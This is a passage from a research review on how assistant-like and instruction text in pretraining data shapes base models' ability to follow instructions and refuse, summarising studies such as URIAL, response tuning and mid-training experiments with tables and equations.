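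Synthetic text can carry an assistant's habits even when it is about an unrelated subject. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues took 11 million school mathematics problems with solutions in Python code and used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model, to rewrite them as worked explanations and as conversations between two students. They wanted to improve the base model's mathematics, but this also trained it on about 6.5 billion tokens of an assistant's explanatory prose. Qwen2 probably learned some of the same habits from its predecessors, since Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write part of Qwen2's pretraining text.

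### What is known about each base model

The table covers models that appear in studies of few-example alignment and a few close relatives. The disclosures for Llama-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 come from Kissane and colleagues' post or from readers' comments on it. Hugging Face quotes the disclosures for Llama-3 and Phi-3.

| Base model | Year | Disclosed | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2023 | 2% Stack Exchange; web crawls from 2017 to 2020 | More answer pages in the crawls; almost no chatbot text | Number of answer pages |
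| Llama-2 | 2023 | Knowledge cutoff of September 2022 | Almost no ChatGPT output | Pretraining mixture |
| Llama-3 | 2024 | Llama 2 helped to build the quality filter | Possibly some chatbot text | Amount of any instruction data |
| Phi-3 | 2024 | Filtered web text plus synthetic text | Some assistant style in the synthetic part | Share and format of that part |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | Filter against "unwanted or unsafe utterances" | Some chatbot text | Whether it includes instruction data |
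| Qwen2 | 2024 | Instruction data; text from earlier Qwen models | Similar practice for Qwen1.5 | Amounts and format |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 8.3 billion tokens of FLAN and 1.2 billion of Stack Exchange in mid-training | Almost no chatbot text in its main web source | Answer pages in the web text |
| OLMoE, January version | 2025 | 16.7 billion tokens of FLAN and 2.5 billion of Stack Exchange in mid-training | Same as OLMo 2 | Same as OLMo 2 |
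| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 28 billion tokens of instructions, questions and thinking traces in mid-training | Some chatbot text, since its crawls run to the end of 2024 | Share of chatbot text |

Only the Allen Institute's models come with a full inventory of their pretraining data. The other models' corpora may contain assistant-like text that isn't listed.

### Why text near the end of training counts for more

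Token counts alone are a poor guide to influence, because a model keeps revising what it learned earlier. A toy model with one adjustable weight $w$ shows why. Suppose that each example $t$ pulls the weight towards its own target $a_t$, with a learning rate $\eta_t$ and a constant curvature $h$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t h\,(w_t - a_t)$$

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the share of the final weight that comes from example $t$:

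$$c_t = \eta_t h \prod_{s>t} (1 - \eta_s h)$$

The factor $\eta_t h$ is how far the example moved the weight, and the product is the fraction of that movement left after all the later examples. Text from before mid-training keeps about $e^{-hS}$ of its influence, where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over the mid-training steps. If $hS$ were 3 (an invented value), earlier text would keep about 5% of its influence and the mid-training text would supply the other 95%, even if it made up only 1% of all tokens.

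As the learning rate falls, each late example moves the weight less, but it also overwrites less of the influence of the examples just before it. The weight then settles near an average of the mid-training text instead of moving sharply towards the last example. Where $h$ is small, most of the earlier influence survives, which may be why a short final stage can change how a model answers without erasing most of what it learned earlier. Real networks have billions of interacting weights, so the toy model explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

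An experiment by Walsh and colleagues suggests that the effect can be very large. They took a 7B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 576 million while lowering the learning rate to zero. Only about 200 million of the added tokens were mathematics, equal to 0.005% of the original 4 trillion. The model's score on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 28.5% to 63.5%.

The mathematics gain appears to have come from the new data rather than from lowering the learning rate, which alone helped with general questions. When the team lowered the rate over 50 billion tokens of the original pretraining mixture, the mathematics score fell to 27%, although an average of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0.

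The mathematics data included GSM8K's own training problems, so it suited the test unusually well. The team also did not test whether the same 200 million tokens would have helped less early in pretraining. The experiment is strong evidence that a little well-chosen text at the end of pretraining can help, but weaker evidence that it helps because it comes at the end.

Even so, developers act as though it matters when in training a model sees such data. The Olmo 3 team kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the main stage of pretraining, partly because there was too little of it to affect a run of 6 trillion tokens. The team also focused on removing test questions from the late stages, citing earlier research that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. OLMo 2's 1.2 billion late tokens of Stack Exchange may therefore have prepared it for LIMA-style examples just as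 well as LLaMA's 28 billion did, but nobody has compared the two.

### How this confounds comparisons of size

Newer base models are often larger, better trained and richer in assistant-like text all at once. Suppose that the number of examples $n$ a model needs to reach some target depends on its parameter count $N$ and on the amount $A$ of assistant-like text it has read, weighted by position:

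$$\log n = a - b\log N - cA$$

If $A$ tends to rise by $\delta$ for each unit of $\log N$ across the models in a study, then a plot of $\log n$ against $\log N$ has a slope of $-(b + c\delta)$. The plot would fall even if size made no difference ($b = 0$). Adding models from more generations would make the line look more certain but would not separate $b$ from $c$.

Comparisons within the original LLaMA family largely avoid this problem, since all four sizes were trained on the same data mixture. The same is probably true of Llama-2. The problem is more serious when a study compares GPT-2 with LLaMA, or Llama-2 with Llama-3, and attributes the difference to a single cause.

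Comparing models within one family doesn't always separate the effect of size from that of training data, however. Walsh and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens, and the 13B and 32B models runs of 100 billion and 300 billion. Each run included 8.3 billion tokens of FLAN for the 7B model and 16.7 billion or 33.9 billion for the larger ones. Olmo 3 32B likewise had a final long-document stage twice as long as the 7B model's, and two thirds of that stage repeated text from the mid-training mixture. If the larger models needed fewer examples, the reason could be these differences in training rather than their size.

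Assistant-like text in pretraining data can also hide an effect of model size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that Olmo3 7B and 32B needed programs of almost equal length to reach their best instruction-following scores. If the study used the final base models, both had already been trained on more than a million assistant examples, which may have removed a difference that would appear between models without that training.

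Small models may benefit most from this kind of preparation. Mid-training raised the average benchmark score by 11.8 points for OLMo 2 1B, 9.9 for the 7B, 9.4 for the 13B and 7.0 for the 32B. However, the larger models had less room to improve, and much of the gain came from mathematics. Walsh and colleagues suggest that models below a certain size may need task-specific data, such as supervised fine-tuning examples, during pretraining to do better than chance on harder tests. If developers do this, the training data of small base models will have a higher proportion of assistant-like text than that of large ones, and comparing the models will understate the effect of size.

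The two base versions of OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, have the same parameter count but were trained on very different amounts of instruction data. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a first release in September 2024 and an improved one in January 2025. The newer version kept the same mixture for the first stage of pretraining but added the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture from OLMo 2 13B, a sixth of which was FLAN, a collection of instruction-following examples.

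## Assistant behaviour in base models before any fine-tuning

Base models answer questions, adopt an assistant's manner and refuse harmful requests when the prompt makes an assistant's reply the likely continuation. This is what we would expect if pretraining teaches a model much of an assistant's job. Models trained on text from before ChatGPT can behave this way too, so chatbot transcripts that leaked into pretraining data don't fully explain it. But the transcripts probably help explain why some newer base models need so little prompting.

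### Three examples in a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) built an assistant without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text in front of every request. The text describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers. The questions concern renewable energy, how a detective might get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers have a warm opening, a list where one is useful, and a short summary. The reply about torture comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

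The idea came from comparing Llama-2 7B with Llama-2-chat, its developer's tuned version. The team had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position $t$, they gave the base model the request $q$ and the chat model's answer so far, $o_{<t}$, and recorded where the base model ranked the chat model's next token:

$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})$$

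The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Their choices differed mostly on stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and matched on most of the words that carried facts.

This method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model only had to continue an answer that the chat model had begun. The models differed most in the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the reply is an answer. Still, Llama-2's knowledge cutoff predates ChatGPT, so the base model probably learned to continue such answers from text that ChatGPT did not write.

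Lin and colleagues tested URIAL by having GPT-4 grade answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy. ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 more requests. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Base model | No examples | One example | Three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | not reported | 4.33 | 4.47 |
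| Mistral-7B | not reported | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.62 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL raised the average score by 1.43 points for Llama-2 7B and 1.41 points for Llama-2 70B. The larger model scored higher both before and after, likely because of its greater general ability, since the two sizes probably shared a pretraining mixture.

The 70B model got most of the benefit from one example, but there is no one-example result for the 7B model, so we can't tell whether it needed more. Mistral-7B with three examples scored the same as the 70B model with one, so differences in pretraining could make up for a tenfold difference in size.

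### Prompting compared with tuning

In Lin and colleagues' test, URIAL beat the official tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2 70B. It did less well in a later comparison on MT-Bench, where every request has a follow-up, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). Zhao's team also had access to the base version of GPT-4.

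| Model | First request, URIAL | First request, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first request, URIAL's disadvantage disappeared as model size increased in the Llama-2 family, but in Llama-3 it only shrank from 1.45 points to 1.25. GPT-4's base model was a full point behind its tuned version. These comparisons are not a fair test of few-example alignment, because developers tuned these models on far more than three examples and improved their methods between generations.

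The follow-up scores are poor partly because all of URIAL's examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Similarly, adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its conversational ability.

Base models can achieve much of URIAL's success without its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first requests, compared with 6.99 with URIAL, and Llama-3.1 8B scored 6.25, compared with 6.95 with URIAL. More random sampling hurt the base model badly but made little difference to the tuned one. A base model can therefore seem unable to follow instructions when the main problem is how the developer samples from it. Both models date from 2024, though, so chatbot text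 in their pretraining data may have helped.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000 from Kaur and colleagues' set. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave almost identical first-request scores up to 50 examples, after which tuning scored higher. For Llama-3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples. It reached its best score with about 20, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match that score. This roughly hundredfold difference is as large as many of the differences in data requirement that people attribute to model size.

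### Tuning on answers alone or on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, investigated what tuning adds by leaving out parts of the training data. In one experiment, called response tuning, they trained only on the answers from LIMA's examples, without the requests. This teaches a model what good answers look like in general, $p(y)$, but not which answer $y$ belongs to which request $x$. In another, they tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles.

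The team chose its base models with pretraining data in mind, because instruction data in the mixture would make success much less surprising. The February 2024 version of OLMo-7B had no instruction data that its developers had added on purpose. Llama-2 7B is a stronger model, but its pretraining data may have included some. However, Llama-2's early cutoff largely rules out leaked ChatGPT transcripts, which OLMo's web text might contain. If both models behave the same way, neither deliberately added instruction data nor leaked transcripts is likely to explain the behaviour alone.

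An AI judge compared each tuned model's answers with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's full examples. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2 7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without the requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
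| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning, which leaves out the requests, worked nearly as well as ordinary tuning. Some answers repeat the request, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin that way, and OLMo's result hardly changed when the team removed the repetition.

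A better explanation is that base models can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues took a request $x$, its own answer $y$, and a good answer $y'$ to some other request, and checked whether

$$p(y \mid x) > p(y' \mid x)$$

The Llama-2 base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to a different question 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning on LIMA. Both probabilities can be tiny, and the base model may be more likely to continue with another question than with either answer. Training on answers makes all good answers more likely, and the model's existing ranking then favours the right one. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in prompts. With the questions removed from URIAL's examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 and Llama-3.1 8B scored 6.83, almost as high as with the full examples.

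The results for narrow tasks are stranger. After training only on poems, a model asked how US states got their names replied in ordinary prose. Only the chess model kept to its task, answering nearly everything with more chess. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that very simple changes to a base model are enough to make it follow instructions, so they wrote three rules by hand. These made ending the answer more likely as it grew longer, discouraged words already used, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. For each next word $w$ after the text $x$, they multiplied the rules' probability by the base model's:

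$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Without any training, Llama-2 7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as with the best narrow task.

The baseline, a Llama-2 7B tuned on LIMA, is a weak assistant by later standards, and the team admits that only one of the three rule-based answers it prints is really good. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that small models need many examples to learn to recognise a request. A 7B base model already seems able to do this, and seems to need tuning mainly to make it answer.

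### Refusals

Base models can refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions and counted replies that opened with common refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply refusing everything.

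The models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 7B. Only LLaMA's pretraining data came entirely from before ChatGPT's release, yet LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests. This is close to the average for all three models, so the two newer models must also have refused about half on average. Chatbot text in the pretraining data therefore made no clear difference to how often base models refused.

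Pretraining data may have affected the wording of refusals. Many refusals from Qwen and Gemma closely resembled a chat model's. LLaMA's output was often a short, blunt refusal or a statement that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. People on web forums often say that they can't help or don't know how, so a model could learn LLaMA's kind of refusal from ordinary human text. The more polished refusals seem more likely to come from chatbot transcripts or instruction data, both of which Qwen's developers may have used.

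In a comment on the post, Kissane's team reports that Pythia 12B, another model from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. Pythia has more parameters than any of the other three models, so parameter count does not explain the differences. General ability might explain them, since LLaMA 7B was trained on over three times as much text as Pythia. When the team added Vicuna's introductory text, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, to the prompt, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming to be incapable. The comment does not give a refusal rate for harmless requests with that prompt, so the added text may simply have made Pythia more likely to refuse any request.

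The refusal rates are imprecise, as the team warns. Small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's behaviour considerably, and the three models had different prompts. Prompting may explain conflicting results for Llama-2 7B. The post credits Qi and colleagues (2024) with finding earlier that the base model refuses, but in Lin and colleagues' test it scored only 1.57 out of 5 for safety with a plain template and no examples. The team also notes that it tested only three models and knows little about how Qwen and Gemma were pretrained. LLaMA's answers were often poor, so its odd refusals could reflect limited ability rather than the absence of chatbot text in its pretraining data.

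Base models can also refuse when they should not. The 15 tokens that Hewitt and colleagues adjusted included "I", "We" and "Should", because base models began mistaken refusals with them. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach a model when to refuse as well as make it refuse more often.

### Answering without a template

Some base models answer questions even when nothing in the prompt indicates that an assistant should reply. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models the text of 500 mathematics questions with no template. GPT-4o mini judged whether each model tried to answer, correctly or not, or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters, tried least often.

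Greater size or general ability can't explain this result, because DeepSeek-V3-Base is much larger and much more capable than the 1.5B Qwen model. Ordinary chatbot text on the web isn't a sufficient explanation either, because DeepSeek-V3-Base appeared at the end of 2024 and its web data probably included plenty of such text.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers. Alibaba had disclosed using question-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining Qwen2.5-Math, the family's mathematics version. The format of the prompt affected accuracy as well. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

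| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek's template for reasoning | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Worked examples made both models worse here, although they usually help a base model. This would make sense if the question alone already matched the format of the pretraining data and the examples moved the prompt away from it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. Neither paper tests the explanation by training a model without that data. Liu and colleagues also asked only mathematics questions, and a model could learn from textbooks to follow a mathematics problem with its solution.

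A small Qwen2.5 base model already shows assistant behaviour that the much larger DeepSeek base model needs a template or tuning to produce. Someone who compared only these two could conclude that small models need fewer alignment examples than large ones.

### Leaked chats or human helpers

Human text seems to be enough to teach a base model the basics of acting as an assistant, since it includes tutors answering students, experts advising strangers and people declining to help. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how, before ChatGPT, Askell and colleagues (2021) turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant with a prompt containing 14 helpful conversations. Assistant chats that leaked into pretraining data better explain the standard wording of newer refusals, and deliberately added instruction data better explains Qwen2.5's habit of answering every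 question.

Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that tuned models sometimes talk as if they were human. For example, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A developer would have little reason to train for this, but we would expect it if the character came partly from human writing. They also note that models draw on fictional AIs and older chatbots, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

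*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of tuned models that separates the default assistant from other roles. They then pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along this direction as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". This made the base models describe supportive and professional human roles, such as therapists and consultants, more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and later becomes associated with being an AI.

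Both base models are from 2024, so their pretraining text could have included chatbot output, yet their output read like a human's. This is good evidence for the human-text interpretation, but the openings may have biased the result, because people write about their jobs far more often than chatbots do.

Models learn to represent character traits very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) looked for internal directions corresponding to evil, flattering, impolite and humorous behaviour in checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely developed by the end of pretraining. Olmo 3's developers added chat data only in mid-training, so the early traits did not come from it. However, none of the four traits is an assistant's helpful manner, and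 the web text may have included some chatbot output from the start.

Characters in the pretraining text can also shape the model that comes out of fine-tuning. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of values, into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, adding only 0.55% to the token count. After identical fine-tuning, a 3B model that had received the reflections throughout pretraining chose risky actions in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than one that had received them only at the end. The gap was about 4 points for a 1.7B model with a fifth as much pretraining. Text seen late in pretraining therefore does not always have more effect, though late reflections worked as well as early ones in helping models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

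The effect depended on the fine-tuning data matching the persona. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on stories about humans can also give the Assistant those characters' traits.

Some of an assistant's preferences seem to come from later training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test where a coin flip decides whether the assistant will get a harmful or a harmless task. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both outcomes about equal probability, while the tuned version gave more to the outcome that led to the harmless task. In Olmo 3, this bias appeared only in the stage after supervised fine-tuning, when developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. It never appeared in the version trained to reason at length. A base model may predict that an assistant would refuse a harmful request without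 giving harmless requests a higher probability.

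## Experiments that add instruction data to pretraining

The most direct way to test whether assistant-like text in pretraining makes alignment easier is to train models of the same size with and without it. These experiments suggest that it does when the instruction data closely resembles what the model has to learn later, but that it may not help when the two are different kinds of instruction. Only one of the studies measured how much less data the model needed. The others measured how good the final model was, so they provide very little evidence about how many fine-tuning examples a model needs.

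### Measuring the saving in tokens

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens each. Nearly all of the text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Each model also trained on 4 million tokens from one target domain, repeated many times. The domains were mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) and instructions (Flan). Four million tokens is about five times the length of LIMA's training set.

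The researchers varied when a model saw the target data and what they mixed with it, then measured its loss on unseen text from the same domain. Since a difference in loss is hard to interpret, they converted it into an amount of data. They chose a reference method that spreads the target data evenly through training, ran it with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted a curve to the losses:

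$$\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}(D) = aD^{b} + c$$

Here $D$ is the number of target tokens and $b$ is negative, so the loss falls towards $c$ as the data grows. Reading the curve backwards gives the amount of target data the reference method would need to match any other method. The data efficiency of method $S_2$ relative to method $S_1$ is the ratio of two such amounts:

$$\frac{\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(L(S_2))}{\hat{L}_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(L(S_1))}$$

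Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ each use 4 million tokens. If the reference method needs 6 million tokens to match $S_1$ and 18 million to match $S_2$, then $S_2$ is three times as efficient as $S_1$.

Standard fine-tuning puts all the target data after all the web text and restarts the learning-rate schedule in between. The team's mid-training baseline also puts the target data last, but uses one continuous schedule in which the learning rate stays constant until the last 10% of training and then falls to zero. They tried changing this baseline with replay, which mixes fresh web text into the final stage, and with early placement, which moves some of the target data into the first stage.

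| Method | Compared with | StarCoder | FineMath | Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning with replay | Standard fine-tuning | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.87 |
| Mid-training baseline | Standard fine-tuning | 9.92 | 6.37 | 2.77 |
| Baseline with replay | Mid-training baseline | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Best schedule, with replay and early placement allowed | Mid-training baseline | 1.53 | 2.49 | 4.80 |

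(A figure caption in the paper assigns 1.87 and 2.06 to FineMath, while the main text assigns them to Flan. The main text is almost certainly right about 2.06. Kotha and Liang calculate that, on a logarithmic scale, replay alone gives 46.0% of the best schedule's gain on Flan and 67.4% on FineMath. The table's figures reproduce both percentages, since $\log 2.06 / \log 4.80 \approx 0.46$ and $\log 1.85 / \log 2.49 \approx 0.67$.)

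On Flan, the best schedule performed as well as the mid-training baseline would with 4.80 times as much target data. Replay alone gave a factor of 2.06, so including some instruction data early contributed another factor of about 2.3. Early placement did not help with code.

The best schedule is 4.80 times as efficient as the baseline, which is itself 2.77 times as efficient as standard fine-tuning, for a combined gain of about 13 times. Much of that gain does not come from putting instructions in the corpus. Kotha and Liang think the baseline does well because it avoids resetting the optimiser and raising the learning rate again. This fits Yano and colleagues' results for pretraining without learning-rate decay.

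The 4.80-fold gain is good evidence that early exposure to instructions saves instruction data overall. It doesn't measure how many fewer examples a developer would need to fine-tune a finished base model, because the 4 million tokens include those the model saw in the first stage. The models were also so small that they did no better than chance on ordinary tests, so loss was the only usable measure. Replay helped about as much when the team increased the parameter count up to fourfold, but they ran that test only with all the target data in the final stage, so it is unknown whether larger models gain as much from early instructions.

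Kotha and Liang suspect that standard fine-tuning wastes data partly through overfitting. They illustrate this with a linear regression that has 400 parameters. When the model is first fitted well to plentiful general data and then to fewer than 400 noisy target points, it mostly learns the noise in the second step. Adding general data back during that step, which is called replay, reduces the damage. In the language models, replay stopped helping once three quarters of the target data was in the first stage. A base model that has already seen many instructions may therefore be easier to fine-tune on a small dataset without special precautions.

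### Mid-training on FLAN, then fine-tuning on LIMA

An experiment with LIMA's own examples had a less encouraging result. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens. They trained the control models only on C4. For the other models, they replaced part of the C4 text with a more specialised source from some point in training onwards. When that source was FLAN, it made up 5% of the text over the last third of training. They then fine-tuned every model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and measured the loss on held-out LIMA text, averaging five runs.

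| Text added to C4 | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.333 | 3.828 | 3.446 | 3.316 |
| FLAN (5%) | 4.342 | 3.836 | 3.471 | 3.316 |
| General knowledge and dialogue (20%) | 4.290 | 3.736 | 3.468 | 3.315 |
| Code (20%) | 4.346 | 3.810 | 3.403 | 3.315 |

Adding FLAN did not reduce the loss at any model size, even though these models were trained on about 2 billion tokens of it, nearly 3,000 times as much text as LIMA contains. The mix that included dialogue helped the two smallest models but not the two larger ones. At 410 million parameters, code did best of the four, which is hard to explain except as noise or a quirk of the training settings.

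This result is compatible with the 4.80-fold gain because Kotha and Liang tested their models on more FLAN data, while Liu and colleagues tested theirs on LIMA, whose answers are much longer. Instruction data seems to reduce the need for more instruction data of the same kind, which would also explain why LaMini-GPT had so little advantage on FLAN.

Model size mattered much more than any of these mixes. Going from 70 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the loss on LIMA by about 1.0, while the best mix lowered it by 0.09. All the models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so this is a clean comparison of performance after 1,000 examples. It does not show whether the smaller models would have needed more examples to reach their best loss, because the fine-tuning set was always the same size.

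Liu and colleagues argue that mid-training helps by bridging the gap between general web text and the fine-tuning data. For a mid-training mix $M$ and a fine-tuning set $T$, they define a proximity advantage:

$$PA(M \to T) = \mathrm{prox}(M,T) - \mathrm{prox}(\text{C4},T)$$

The proximity score combines how much vocabulary two datasets share with how similar their token frequencies are. Mixes with a larger proximity advantage gave larger gains, with a correlation of 0.87 for the 70M model. The clearest case is code, which reduced the 1B model's loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888 when added in mid-training. None of the unrelated mixes changed that loss noticeably. LIMA is mostly ordinary English prose, so the pretraining data was probably already so similar to it that no mix could be much closer.

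However, this measure ignores word order, so shuffling LIMA's words would not change the score. It therefore can't show whether a suitable response follows a request, which is what makes text assistant-like. The loss doesn't isolate responses either, because the team computed it over LIMA's prompts as well. Loss was also a poor guide to answer quality in LIMA's original training. The experiment is strong evidence that FLAN did not make LIMA's text easier to predict, but weaker evidence about whether FLAN would have produced a better assistant.

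A closer starting point should also protect what a model already knows. Liu and colleagues show, under standard smoothness assumptions, that fine-tuning raises the loss on general text by at most

$$\eta\,\Big(S\,G - \sum_{k} c_k\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $S$ limits how sharply the general-text loss can curve. $G$ is the gap between the model's starting loss on the fine-tuning data and the best achievable one, so it is smaller when the model starts out closer to the target. The number $c_k$ is the dot product of the two losses' gradients at step $k$. It is negative, and so raises the limit, when the two kinds of text pull the weights in opposite directions. With mathematics in mid-training, the 1B model's loss on general text after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 3.018 instead of 3.134. With FLAN in mid-training and LIMA as the target, it was 2.900 either way.

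In both studies, switching abruptly from web text to specialised text was wasteful. A 160M model trained on 20% code from early on reached a loss of 2.134 on Python after fine-tuning. A model that switched to pure code late in pretraining reached a worse loss of 2.219, even though it saw about twice as many code tokens. The two runs differ in both timing and mixture, so either could explain the gap.

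### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) goes much further and replaces the pretraining documents altogether with pairs of instructions and answers. The researchers turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks for the specifics. They matched the templates to web documents and had a small language model fill in the blanks and extract an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A second model graded the pairs, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5. They then pretrained one model on about 300 billion tokens of these pairs and a control on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

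The main experiments used models with 1.8 billion parameters, and the team repeated the comparison at two other sizes. MixEval combines questions from many academic tests. The AlpacaEval columns give the percentage of comparisons won by the model that learned from instructions.

| Size | MixEval, documents | MixEval, instructions | AlpacaEval, against documents at the same size | AlpacaEval, against documents at the next size up |
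|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 18.5 | 31.9 | 65.1% | 49.2% |
| 1.8B | 24.0 | 33.0 | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| 7B | 33.0 | 42.6 | 59.0% | not tested |

The 1.8B model trained on instructions tied with a 7B model trained on documents, so using instructions instead of documents helped about as much as a fourfold increase in parameters. The advantage on AlpacaEval shrank as the models got larger. On MT-Bench-101, another test with an AI judge, the 1.8B instruction model scored 3.9 out of 10 against 3.5 for the document model of the same size, but the 7B instruction model scored slightly lower than its counterpart (4.3 against 4.4). Small models may gain more from instruction data, although three sizes are not enough to be sure.

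None of the models went through fine-tuning afterwards, and that is a serious limitation for the question of few-example alignment. The controls had to answer requests without ever having trained on the format. A thousand examples might have closed much of the gap. Patel and colleagues checked responses by hand and report that all the models answered reasonably well, but some of the scores suggest that format was still a problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, the 1.8B control scored 28.0% and the instruction model 45.2%. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, they scored 20.4% and 20.9%. The two models seem to have known about equally much, and the control was worse at showing it. (With a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, trivia scores did rise from 3.2% to 13.2%, so the effect is not always limited to format.)

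More than half of the gain in AlpacaEval win rate came from discarding weaker pairs. Without the grading step, the 1.8B instruction model won 54.9% of its comparisons with the control, down from 63.6%, though its MixEval score was just as high.

The kind of instruction data also mattered here. Another 1.8B model was trained on synthetic questions and answers from Nemotron-CC, the corpus of rewritten web text that Olmo 3 drew on. It beat the document-trained control on MixEval (27.1 against 24.0), but it lost to the FineInstructions model in 76.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, more often than the control did. The Nemotron-CC questions often made sense only alongside their source document, so they were better practice for reading comprehension than for giving advice.

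### Whether more fine-tuning can make up the difference

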